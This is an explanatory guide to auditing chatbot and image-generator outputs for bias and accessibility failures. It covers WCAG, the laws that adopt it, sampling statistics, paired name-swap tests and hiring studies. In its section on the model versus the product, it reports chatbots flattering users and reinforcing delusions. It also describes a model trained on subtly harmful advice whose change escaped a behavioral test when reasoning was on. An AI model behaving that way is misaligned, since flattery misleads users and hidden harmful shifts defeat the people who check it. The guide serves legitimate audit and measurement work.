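# Measuring bias and accessibility failures in generative AI text and image outputs

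## What counts as a failure, and compared with what

Generative AI systems, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini, produce text, images, web pages and files in response to requests, usually typed in plain language. An audit systematically tests a system's outputs against a stated standard. Auditors are usually outsiders, such as researchers, regulators or prospective customers. Some audits examine how the outputs treat and portray different groups of people, while others check whether the statements in them are true or whether disabled people can use them.

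One request can go wrong in all of these ways. Suppose a city employment office asks a chatbot for an illustrated PDF leaflet about a job fair. The text may steer women toward the care-work stands and men toward engineering. The picture may show only men. The leaflet may give the wrong date. The PDF may also lack tags, the hidden layer that marks headings, images and reading order. It could then look fine on screen but come out jumbled through a blind jobseeker's screen reader, the software that reads content aloud or sends it to a braille display.

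Bias means either unequal treatment or skewed representation. A system treats people unequally when it gives them different advice or decisions because of the group they belong to. Its representation is skewed when it stereotypes a group or shows too few or too many of its members. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of the hidden instructions that steer chatbots, makes a similar distinction between allocative and representational bias. A system can have one kind without the other. For example, a chatbot that gives everyone the same recommendations may still draw every nurse as a woman.

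An output is unreliable when it states something false or invented, and a system is unreliable when it answers the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measure this inconsistency with test–retest agreement, the probability that two runs on the same question are both right or both wrong. If a chatbot gives the date of the fair correctly in four runs out of five, those runs form ten pairs, of which six are both right and none are both wrong, so agreement is 0.6. A chatbot that was wrong in all five runs would score 1.0, so the figure means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

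An accessibility failure is a barrier in the output that stops a disabled person from reading or operating it, or makes doing so much harder than it is for others. A test for unequal treatment, which compares answers between groups, can miss such a failure because a chatbot may send everyone the same file even though some recipients cannot read it.

### Four reference points

Each of these definitions implies a comparison, so the auditor has to state what the outputs are compared with. The standard can be equal treatment, a population figure, a known fact or a technical rule.

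Testing for equal treatment requires no outside data. The auditor sends two versions of a request that differ in one detail, such as a jobseeker's name, and compares the answers. If 30 of 100 answers for Mark mention the engineering stands and 18 of 100 answers for Maria do, the disparity is 12 percentage points. The disparity doesn't show which rate is better, or whether either is good. If the answers for both names were equally bad, it would be zero.

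An auditor can mark an output right or wrong against a known fact, such as the date of a fair on the organizer's own notice, provided the auditor records when the fact held, since organizers sometimes postpone fairs. A technical rule works in a similar way because it specifies in advance what a file must contain, in terms that a tester can check.

Population figures cause the most argument. In the table's example, 40 of 100 generated pictures of an engineer show a woman. The table compares that 40% with three reference figures, using two different pass rules. Of the three, only parity is a real standard. The other two are made up for the example, and an auditor would replace them with numbers from a labor survey or a university register.

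| Reference figure for women | Difference | Rule: no fewer women than the reference | Rule: within 5 points of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 50% | −10 points | Fail | Fail |
| Engineering workforce, assumed 20% | +20 points | Pass | Fail |
| Engineering students, assumed 38% | +2 points | Pass | Pass |

The pictures are the same in every row. Someone who wants to call the generator biased against women can pick the first row, someone who wants to call it biased against men can pick the second, and a vendor will like the third. (Sampling error is a further complication, since 100 pictures pin down a share only roughly.)

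The right benchmark for pictures of engineers depends on what the pictures are for. If they describe the profession as it stands, the workforce share is the natural benchmark, though the auditor must still decide which country and year to use and which jobs count as engineering. If they invite people to apply, as in a job-fair leaflet, there is a good case for parity, because copying the present workforce also copies its imbalance. Measurement can't settle which benchmark to use, so the auditor has to choose openly, before seeing the results.

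### Screen readers, alt text and WCAG

For accessibility, the usual reference point is a technical rule, and these rules are easier to understand with some knowledge of screen readers. A screen reader works through the text and code of a page and presents one item at a time. WebAIM's *Designing for Screen Reader Compatibility* compares this to an automated telephone menu, because the listener cannot glance over the whole layout. Experienced users compensate by listening fast, often at 300 words a minute or more, and by using the page's structure to navigate. The software announces each heading with its level, and in a properly coded table it reads the column or row heading as the user enters a cell. It does not announce large bold type as a heading if the text only looks like one.

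Alt text is a written description of an image that a screen reader speaks aloud for people who cannot see it. According to WebAIM, most screen readers skip an image that has no alt text, so a listener may never learn that a leaflet contains a map. The *Images Tutorial* from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the web's technical standards, calls for at least a short description of the essential information in an informative image, and a deliberately empty description for a purely decorative one, such as an ornamental border. Empty alt text is therefore a failure only when the image conveys information, as a map does.

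W3C also publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). According to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*, the current version, 2.2, has 13 guidelines under four principles: content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Each guideline has testable success criteria at level A, AA or AAA. Content meets level AA if it meets every A and AA criterion. For example, AA requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background, and AAA requires at least 7 to 1.

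WCAG 2.1 (2018) added 17 criteria to WCAG 2.0 (2008), and WCAG 2.2 (2023) added nine more, six of them at level A or AA. The older criteria are unchanged except for one about code parsing, which W3C now treats as obsolete, so a page that meets 2.2 also meets 2.1 and 2.0. An auditor who tests against 2.2 AA and records the result for each criterion can report results for all three versions. A companion guide helps auditors apply the criteria to documents and other software.

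An output can meet accessibility criteria without being usable, and research relies heavily on the criteria. Aljedaani and Mollik's (2026) review, *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility*, found that WCAG was the main standard used, few studies considered the separate guidance on cognitive accessibility, and evaluations often did not directly involve disabled people.

### Where WCAG has legal force

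WCAG binds nobody until a government adopts it, and governments have adopted different versions. This is the position in early December 2026:

| Law | Who must comply | Standard | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with Disabilities Act, title II | State and local governments, population 50,000 or more | WCAG 2.1 AA | April 26, 2027 |
| The same | Smaller governments and special districts | WCAG 2.1 AA | April 26, 2028 |
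| Rehabilitation Act, section 504 | Recipients of US health department funds, 15 or more employees | WCAG 2.1 AA | May 11, 2027 |
| The same | Recipients with fewer than 15 employees | WCAG 2.1 AA | May 10, 2028 |
| Rehabilitation Act, section 508 | US federal agencies | WCAG 2.0 AA | Applies now |
| EU Web Accessibility Directive | Public bodies in the EU | EN 301 549, with WCAG 2.1 AA | Applies now |
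| European Accessibility Act | Companies selling covered products and services in the EU | EN 301 549 as the usual route | Since June 28, 2025 |

The first four dates are a year later than the original ones. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved the deadlines for state and local government only days before the first was due. Nordqvist (2026), in *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software*, still gave the new dates in late November. The Department moved the deadlines partly because it had expected technology to take over more of the repair work, but found that generative AI does not yet fix inaccessible content reliably at scale. It also noted that public bodies were using generative AI to make large amounts of new content that may be inaccessible. The Department may still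 propose changes to the substance of the rule, but the general duty under the Act to keep services accessible applies in the meantime.

The Department of Health and Human Services' *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) followed in May for organizations that receive its funding. A legal summary on Mondaq confirms that the technical standard stayed at WCAG 2.1 AA. Both rules cover content that an organization provides through a contractor, so a city cannot transfer the duty to the vendor of its leaflet tool. Federal agencies follow the oldest standard, WCAG 2.0 AA, which a 2017 revision of section 508 adopted, according to a11ybot's *Accessibility Standards*.

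European accessibility law relies on EN 301 549, a technical standard that incorporates WCAG and adds other requirements. Passing WCAG 2.1 alone therefore does not give a public body the legal presumption that it complies with the Web Accessibility Directive, as web-directive.eu's *Where can I find information about web accessibility standards?* points out. The Accessibility Act covers private businesses in sectors including e-commerce, banking, e-books and consumer electronics, according to Deque's *EN 301 549*.

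A new edition of the standard, V4.1.1, moves the baseline to WCAG 2.2 AA but is not yet in force. Wilson (2026), in *EAA*, a review of the Accessibility Act's first year, dates the change to September 2026, but that is when the text was published. According to the National Disability Authority (2026), an Irish public body whose staff worked on the revision, the edition takes legal effect only when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which the Authority expects on December 16, 2026. The Commission must first verify that the text meets the requirements of both laws (Antonucci Rezende, 2026, *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out*). Until the new edition is cited, the 2021 edition and WCAG 2.1 remain in force.

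Two French cases that Wilson describes show that an audit score can be a poor guide to the legal result. The supermarket chain Carrefour argued that its website met 71% of France's national accessibility standard, about double its score three years earlier. In mid-2026 the court still gave it six months to conform, with a penalty for each day after that, reasoning that what counted was whether people could use the site. Disabled testers found failures in 9 of the 13 areas they examined on the site of another retailer, Auchan, but the court dismissed that case because the company's revenue fell below a threshold in an older French law. The complainants have appealed.

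### The model and the product

An auditor also has to decide whether to test the model, which is the trained network, or the product, which is the app around it, with its hidden instructions, tools and filters. Many auditors test the model through a developer interface, or API, because a script can then send thousands of requests and control settings such as how much randomness goes into each answer. The employment office in the example would probably use a product, ChatGPT, instead.

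Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts through the API and the chat interface to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five times each, using questions from nine benchmarks (standard test sets). They asked each question in a fresh chat with memory off and sent the paired requests within seconds of each other. The API answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate, and their test–retest agreement was 2.1 points higher. For ChatGPT, the gap between the two routes was about as large as the gap between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on social stereotypes, was one of the benchmarks with a significant gap, so the choice of route can affect bias audits too.

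Several things could produce such a gap. A product normally puts a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions, before the user's message. Companies generally keep these prompts private, as *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) observes. In *Position is Power*, moving information about a person's group from the user's message to the system prompt increased bias in every tested model's descriptions, and the effect grew with model size. Products may also filter answers, search the web, draw on earlier chats or route a request to a different version of the model without telling the user. Some image products rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it.

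Wang and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding publicly circulated system prompts to their API calls and varying the randomness and reasoning settings. These changes altered the answers but did not reliably remove the gap. The prompts may have been out of date, and the researchers could only approximately match each chat product to an API model because the companies do not disclose exactly which version the product uses. They also switched off web search and other tools where they could, which most users do not do, so the difference in everyday use could be larger or smaller than 3.4 points.

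The difference between API and chat product results does not always run in the same direction. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two older ChatGPT models and graded the replies for faults such as flattery and reinforcing delusions. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much of this behavior through the API as in the chat product. GPT-5 showed more of it in the chat product, by a smaller margin. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations per condition and the two human graders agreed only moderately, though the main results held with either grader's scores. An auditor therefore cannot estimate a chat product's result by applying a standard correction to the API result.

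Claims about what the public receives should be tested on the product itself. The API is better for comparing models under controlled settings, or for imitating a vendor's tool if the vendor will share its system prompt. Either way, the results should include the test date. When Kirgis and colleagues retested an API endpoint two months later, under the same name, its behavior had reversed.

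## Choosing prompts, repetitions and sample size

A chatbot can answer the same request differently a minute later, even if the company has changed nothing. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software normally picks among them partly at random. A screenshot of a biased answer therefore shows that the system can produce it, but not how often. People tend to post the offensive replies, and if such a reply has a 1% chance of appearing, someone who presses "regenerate" 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one.

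An audit's estimate of a rate needs an error bar. If a share p of n independent outputs show some behavior, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is √(p(1 − p)/n). The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeats of the audit. In the job-fair example, 30 of 100 answers for Mark and 18 of 100 for Maria mentioned the engineering stands. The standard error of a difference between separate samples is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), here 6 percentage points, so the interval around the 12-point gap runs from about 0.3 to 24 points. The audit therefore barely shows that a gap exists and leaves its size very uncertain.

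These formulas are old, but people who tested language models seldom used them until recently. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the usual starting point. A few projects had already published intervals, but Miller, who works at Anthropic, set out a framework that also covers grouped questions, comparisons between models and sample size. Much of the methods work of 2025 and 2026 builds on it.

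### Which prompts, and in how many wordings

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a larger, unseen population of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes performance on the fixed set of questions from performance across that wider population. The estimate for the wider population has a wider interval, because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. An office that always sends the same six stock requests needs only the performance on those six. Anyone who writes about "what ChatGPT tells jobseekers" is making a claim about a wider population, and has to say which jobseekers it includes, what language they use and what they ask for.

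Outsiders can rarely observe that population, because the companies hold the logs. Kirgis and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis from September 2025 that put 70% of consumer ChatGPT use outside work, but independent evaluators can't verify that figure. If it is right, an audit built only on hiring prompts covers a small part of what people do with the product. For a single tool, an auditor can get more representative prompts by sampling the office's own logs or asking jobseekers to write down what they would type. Borrowing prompts from an existing benchmark takes less work, but Kirgis and colleagues, who did this, warn that their prompts may not represent real users.

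Prompts that look like a test may also distort the results. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, a 2025 paper on gender bias, varies how much the prompt reveals about what is being tested, and its subtitle describes the biases as "brittle". It also cites earlier work in which formatting changes alone moved accuracy on a classification task by up to 76 points.

One wording is therefore too few. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to six models in three additional wordings. The size of the measured bias varied but its direction stayed the same, which suggests that an auditor who has used a single wording should trust the direction of a gap more than its size. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses twelve wordings per test case because a prompt generator had typically run out of new vocabulary by then. Twelve is a reasonable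 default, but running out of new vocabulary doesn't show that the bias estimate has stopped changing.

A small pilot is a better guide to how to spend the budget. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) separated the sources of error in a safety benchmark that uses language models to grade another model's outputs. Differences between graders, including their disagreements over particular items and wordings, accounted for 73% of the variance in the final score. Wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by about half at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repetitions, at 120 times the cost, cut it by only a further 5%. Standard errors that ignored these sources of error were 53–70% too small in Messing's safety and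 ideology tests. Collecting more items does not fix this, because every item passes through the same grader.

Rewordings also don't count as new questions. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote 30 questions in six wordings each for two of the test sets and treated the resulting 180 prompts as 30 independent units.

### How many repetitions

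Repeating a prompt raises the same difficulty. Suppose an auditor sends 50 prompts 20 times each and collects 1,000 outputs. Outputs from one prompt resemble each other, so they carry less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of outputs per prompt and ρ is the within-prompt correlation. ρ is 0 if outputs from the same prompt are no more alike than outputs from different prompts, and 1 if outputs from the same prompt are identical. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 outputs give about as much precision as 95 independent ones.

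| Prompts × repetitions (ρ = 0.5) | Outputs | Design effect | Worth in independent outputs | 95% margin for a rate near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 | ±14 points |
| 50 × 5 | 250 | 3 | 83 | ±11 points |
| 50 × 20 | 1,000 | 10.5 | 95 | ±10 points |
| 50 × 100 | 5,000 | 50.5 | 99 | ±10 points |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±3 points |

Repeating these 50 prompts cannot raise the effective sample size above 100. After the first few repetitions, the money is better spent on new prompts, unless the auditor cares only about those 50. In that case the only sampling error is run-to-run variation, which more repetitions reduce.

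*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the formula against real results. When 100 school math problems each came from a different template, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw of problems to the next. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation ρ was 0.74 within a math template but only about 0.04 among programming tasks from the same code repository, so an auditor has to estimate it from a pilot or earlier results. A pilot on 15 source questions predicted the loss of precision on the math problems almost exactly, but only after Qiu adjusted for the limited pool of templates. The textbook formula's prediction was 13–21% too low.

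The simplest safe analysis is to average the repetitions for each prompt and treat the averages as the data. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly averages about two billion data points by named entity before testing, because at that volume almost any difference would look significant. Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends, account for the grouping of related data points with a formula instead. On a reading test with several questions per passage, they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors. They become unreliable when there are few clusters, as Qiu found with ten or fewer sources.

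### Settings and version

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into each answer. *BiasLab* (2026), a framework for measuring workplace bias, sets it to zero to make results reproducible. Miller advises against changing it merely to reduce noise. Suppose a chatbot recommends engineering to a particular jobseeker 60% of the time at its usual temperature. At zero it would pick the likelier answer every time, and the audit would report 100%. Some variation remains even at zero, for example because of how the provider batches requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments' AI institutes. An auditor measuring what the public receives should keep the default temperature and average over repeated answers.

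The reasoning setting, which controls whether a model works through a problem before answering, can determine a test's result. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share grew, whereas with reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice until that share passed three-quarters. A vendor who tests with reasoning on and then switches it off to save money has not tested the configuration it deploys.

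The institutes advise evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the code version, the prompt templates and all settings, and to keep full logs of all inputs and outputs of the model and any AI grader. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different capabilities, for example if one compresses it. The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do and sets aside those of how they tend to behave, but its record-keeping rules suit a bias audit equally well. For a chat product, the auditor should also note the account type and whether memory and web search were on.

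A version name helps only if it always refers to the same version. Kirgis and colleagues saw behavior reverse on an endpoint called gpt-5-chat-latest, a name that OpenAI can point to a new version at any time. In mid-August 2025 the endpoint showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior, and in early October the ratio was roughly reversed. An auditor who repeated the August test exactly in October would have contradicted it, and both results could have been right. The matching GPT-4o endpoint hardly changed.

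Where the provider offers a dated version, the auditor should use it, though it can't be tested again once the company withdraws it. Where there is no dated version, alternating the two groups' prompts protects the comparison from updates. If all of Mark's requests go out on Monday and all of Maria's on Tuesday, an update on Monday night will look like gender bias. Repeating a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of the audit can reveal a change, but the auditor needs to know how often an unchanged system gives different answers to the same prompt. Kaplan cites a comparison of 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that put this rate at 2.8% and 7.0%.

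### How large a sample a gap needs

Before choosing a sample size, the auditor chooses how often to accept a false alarm when there is no gap, conventionally 5% (the significance level), and how often to detect a real gap of a given size, conventionally 80% (the power). For two separate samples with true rates p₁ and p₂ that differ by d:

outputs per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

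For rates of 51% and 49%, this gives 7.85 × 0.4998 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 outputs per group. For 55% and 45%, it gives about 390. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times the sample. The starting rate also matters, since telling 1% from 3%, which is also a two-point gap, takes only about 770 outputs per group.

A paired prompt test, which sends each request under both names, can need far fewer outputs than a test with two separate samples. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 pairs and records whether each answer mentions engineering. In 40 pairs only the answer for name A does, in 20 only the answer for name B does, and in the other 940 the two answers agree. The gap is (40 − 20)/1,000, or 2 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 3.5 points. If the name made no difference, the 60 disagreements would split roughly evenly,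 and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √60. The test statistic is z = 20/√60 ≈ 2.6, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 1% of the time. For 80% power to detect a 2-point gap at this rate of disagreement, the auditor would need about 1,180 pairs, or 2,360 outputs, compared with 19,600 outputs for two separate samples with rates near 50%.

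The saving depends on how rarely the pairs disagree, here 6% of the time. If each answer were a coin toss, half of the pairs would disagree and pairing would save nothing. Repetition helps more in a paired comparison than in estimating a single rate, because averaging several answers to each version of a prompt removes some of the randomness. In comparisons between models, Wang (2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*) found that run-to-run noise typically exceeds the noise from the choice of questions when the comparison is paired. On a test of 164 programming tasks, two models with accuracy around 50% had to differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

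Standard sample-size calculators can mislead for paired comparisons. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that a common shortcut is wrong by a factor of about two when the comparison is close. The shortcut multiplies the sample size for separate groups by one minus the correlation between them. Kotawala also found that 11 of 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard had too few questions to meet the usual targets of 5% significance and 80% power.

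Rare failures need a different calculation. If an auditor runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures, the standard-error formula gives zero. But a system with a true failure rate of 1% would still produce no failures in 300 trials about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the result is compatible with a rate of about 1%. At 95% confidence, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials. This limit applies only if the trials are independent. If the 300 trials were 30 prompts sent ten times each, and the repetitions nearly always agreed, the limit would be closer to 10%.

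In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show by simulation that the ordinary interval is too narrow for small samples, even when some trials fail. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software provides, or a simple Bayesian one. With no failures in 300 trials, the Wilson interval's upper end is 1.3%, slightly above the rule of thumb's figure because the Wilson interval is two-sided.

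### Positive controls

An audit may find no gap because the system is fair or because the test can't detect the problem. A positive control is a case with a planted bias or fault that the test should detect. The auditor of the job-fair chatbot could secretly instruct a copy of it to leave engineering out of some answers to women, and run the whole procedure on that copy. The planted bias should be about as large as the smallest one the audit claims to detect, since a test that detects a 40-point gap may still miss a 5-point one.

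Kaplan used models trained on harmful advice as positive controls of varying strength. The behavioral test missed the change when reasoning was on, although readings of the model's internal state had shifted. A single overall score would also have missed it, because the change was concentrated in a few kinds of behavior. Kaplan paired these controls with a null test, which compares two batches from the same unchanged model and should find no difference. In a name audit, this test would compare two batches of outputs for Mark. If they often differ as much as the outputs for Mark and Maria do, the audit is measuring noise.

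### Many comparisons and registration in advance

Audits often test many groups, topics and models at once. If there are no real gaps and an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.25%, which requires a z of about 3.0. The paired result above has a z of 2.6, so it would be significant as the only comparison but not as one of 20. The stricter threshold also makes real gaps easier to miss, so auditors who are screening for leads often use a method that instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results.

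*PowerBench* (2026), which compares refusals across eight languages, points out that the gap between the highest and lowest rates is positive by chance even when the true rates are equal, because some language always has the highest rate. With 100 outputs for each of eight groups and a true rate of 50% in every group, the expected gap is about 14 percentage points. To check whether an observed gap could be due to chance, an auditor can shuffle the group labels thousands of times and count how often a gap at least as large appears.

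No correction for multiple comparisons works if the auditor hides how many were tried. Messing cites a reanalysis of studies that used language models to label data, in which someone free to choose the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects. Preregistration limits that freedom by having the auditor file a dated plan before collecting the main data. The plan gives the reference point, prompts, number of repetitions, grader, main comparison, treatment of refusals and rule for stopping. The institutes call this best practice in their guidance, and also tell evaluators to tune their prompts on data excluded from the final results. The auditor can still report an unexpected gap as a hypothesis to test on new prompts.

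### Gaps that matter

Statistical significance means only that the data are hard to reconcile with a gap of zero. With a million independent outputs per group, a gap of 0.2 percentage points between two rates near 50% is significant, but few people would change a decision because of it. A small audit can fail to detect a gap of 10 points.

The remedy is to decide before the audit starts how large a gap must be to matter, and then compare that threshold with the whole confidence interval. The paired example has an interval of 0.5 to 3.5 points. If the threshold is 5 points, the gap is real but too small to matter. If the threshold is 1 point, the audit has not settled whether the gap matters, because the interval includes values above and below 1. A finding of "no gap" holds only if the interval excludes every gap as large as the threshold.

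The threshold depends on what the output decides and how many people it reaches. A gap of 2 percentage points in who hears about a stand means that 2,000 more people miss out for every 100,000 in the disadvantaged group. In hiring, small average differences can also lead to larger gaps at the cutoff. According to the supplement to Gaebler, Goel and colleagues' *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), differences in models' ratings of job applicants translated into gaps of a few percentage points in hiring rates, with the largest gaps where the bar for hiring was highest.

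## Testing whether a name, gender or dialect changes the answer

For at least fifty years, social scientists have tested employers for discrimination by sending them fictitious job applications. In a famous experiment from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago. They put names common among White Americans, such as Emily, on some résumés and names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha, on others. The White names drew 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In 2022 Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported a gap of 1.6 points from about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) take both experiments as the human baseline for their audit of language models, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

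In the paired prompt test, a model takes the place of the employer in a résumé experiment. Field researchers usually vary other details along with the name and compare averages, because an employer would notice the same résumé under two names. An auditor testing a chatbot can send the same request again with only one detail changed, because a fresh chat with memory off has no record of the first request.

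### Running a paired test

In the job-fair example, an auditor might ask whether the office's chatbot recommends Maria for an engineering interview as readily as Mark. The procedure has six steps.

1. Take a realistic case: an actual job posting, a plausible résumé and the instructions an employer would give, including how many applicants will get an interview.
2. Copy the case and change only the cue. Names also turn up in email addresses and references, and pronouns have to match, so the auditor has to change those too. Each group needs many names.
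3. Ask the model in a separate chat which gender or ethnic group it would guess, to check that the cue works.
4. Randomize the order. When the model compares two applicants, each group should come first half the time, and each résumé should carry a name from each group.
5. Ask for an answer that software can count, such as yes or no, a score or a choice, and record refusals separately for each group.
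6. Subtract one group's rate or average score from the other's.

Gao and colleagues, for example, tested GPT-3.5-turbo on 24,024 pairs, each with one White name and one Black name. The output was yes for only the White name in 953 pairs and for only the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Both names got the same answer in the other 94% of pairs.

The gap between two groups can be near zero even when many individual answers change with the name. GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, changed its decision on whether to interview the applicant in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total, but these changes favored each group almost equally often. Some of them may be run-to-run noise, which a null test would measure by sending each résumé twice under the same name.

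### Rating applicants one at a time

Gaebler and colleagues built their audit from real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, obtained through a public records request. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, an earlier version of the study, reports that they used the 801 applicants who had supplied both a résumé and a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four ethnic groups and two genders. Each model read the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, summarized the applicant's qualifications and gave a hiring score from 1 to 5. When the researchers asked the models to identify the applicants' race and gender, the answers matched the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time in most cases.

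Across the eight models in that version, women scored moderately higher than men. Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored higher than White ones, though the differences were smaller in models from the French company Mistral. The pattern held for GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompt, told the model to follow US anti-discrimination guidelines, left out the interviews, or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. The study later grew to 11 models, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*.

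Gao and colleagues invented four pairs of matching profiles for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings and told 14 models to answer only yes or no to a phone interview. The table gives results for seven of the models. A positive gap means the model favored White names or men, and the share of yes answers comes from the race test.

| Model | Released | Answered yes | White minus Black, points | Men minus women, points |
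|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

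None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favored White names. Seven favored Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Two more did so by about 0.4 points, but those results lose significance after a correction for 14 tests. The other four showed no clear gap.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across model generations, but their only older model is GPT-3.5-turbo, which said yes to 91% of applicants and so barely screened anyone. It said yes to Black names 98% as often as to White ones, whereas employers in the 2004 experiment called Black names back about two-thirds as often. The gaps in percentage points, 2.12 for the model and 3.2 for the employers, make the two look far more alike than they are. In the Texas audit, GPT-3.5 leaned toward women and minority applicants. That audit also covered other 2023 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found no general tilt toward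 White applicants. The later models do differ from GPT-3.5-turbo on Gao and colleagues' task, but that doesn't show that chatbots in general favored White applicants in 2023.

Some of the older evidence of pro-White bias comes from tests of embedding models rather than chatbots. Embedding models turn each text into a list of numbers, so that software can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested them in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. According to a summary by the recruiting-software company Pin, White names came out ahead in 85.1% of tests, and Black men's names never came out ahead of White men's. These figures count how often a group came out ahead but don't measure the size of its lead. Embedding models also don't write answers or follow instructions to be fair, so the study is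 a weak guide to how a chatbot from the same year would have behaved.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried to provoke bias by making the task more like real hiring. They found little bias with simple prompts that included warnings against it. They then kept the warnings and added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. Where gaps appeared, the rates were higher for Black than White candidates and for women than men.

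*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for three newer models. Differences by race or gender stayed very small, even with weaker candidates, looser prompts and culture-fit language. A positive control confirmed that the models' ratings responded to real differences in candidate quality, though a small planted demographic bias would have been a stricter control. The two audits used different models and different prompts, and either could explain the contrast.

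### Choosing between two applicants

Recruiters often compare applicants side by side, and this format can produce gaps that individual ratings don't. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to pick the better of two résumés, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. The test covered 70 professions with ten job descriptions each. Every pair went to each model twice, with the names swapped the second time, which produced 30,690 usable choices. The models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 significantly favored women.

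The order of the résumés mattered more than gender. The models picked the first applicant 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favored whoever came first. Because Rozado swapped the names, each gender came first equally often, so the order effect doesn't skew the gender result. If the two effects add up, a woman would win about 70% of the time when listed first and 43% when listed second, so an auditor who always put the man first would wrongly conclude that the models favor men.

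An employer who uses an alphabetical list has the same problem, since applicants called Adams would benefit from appearing near the top. One precaution is to run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie.

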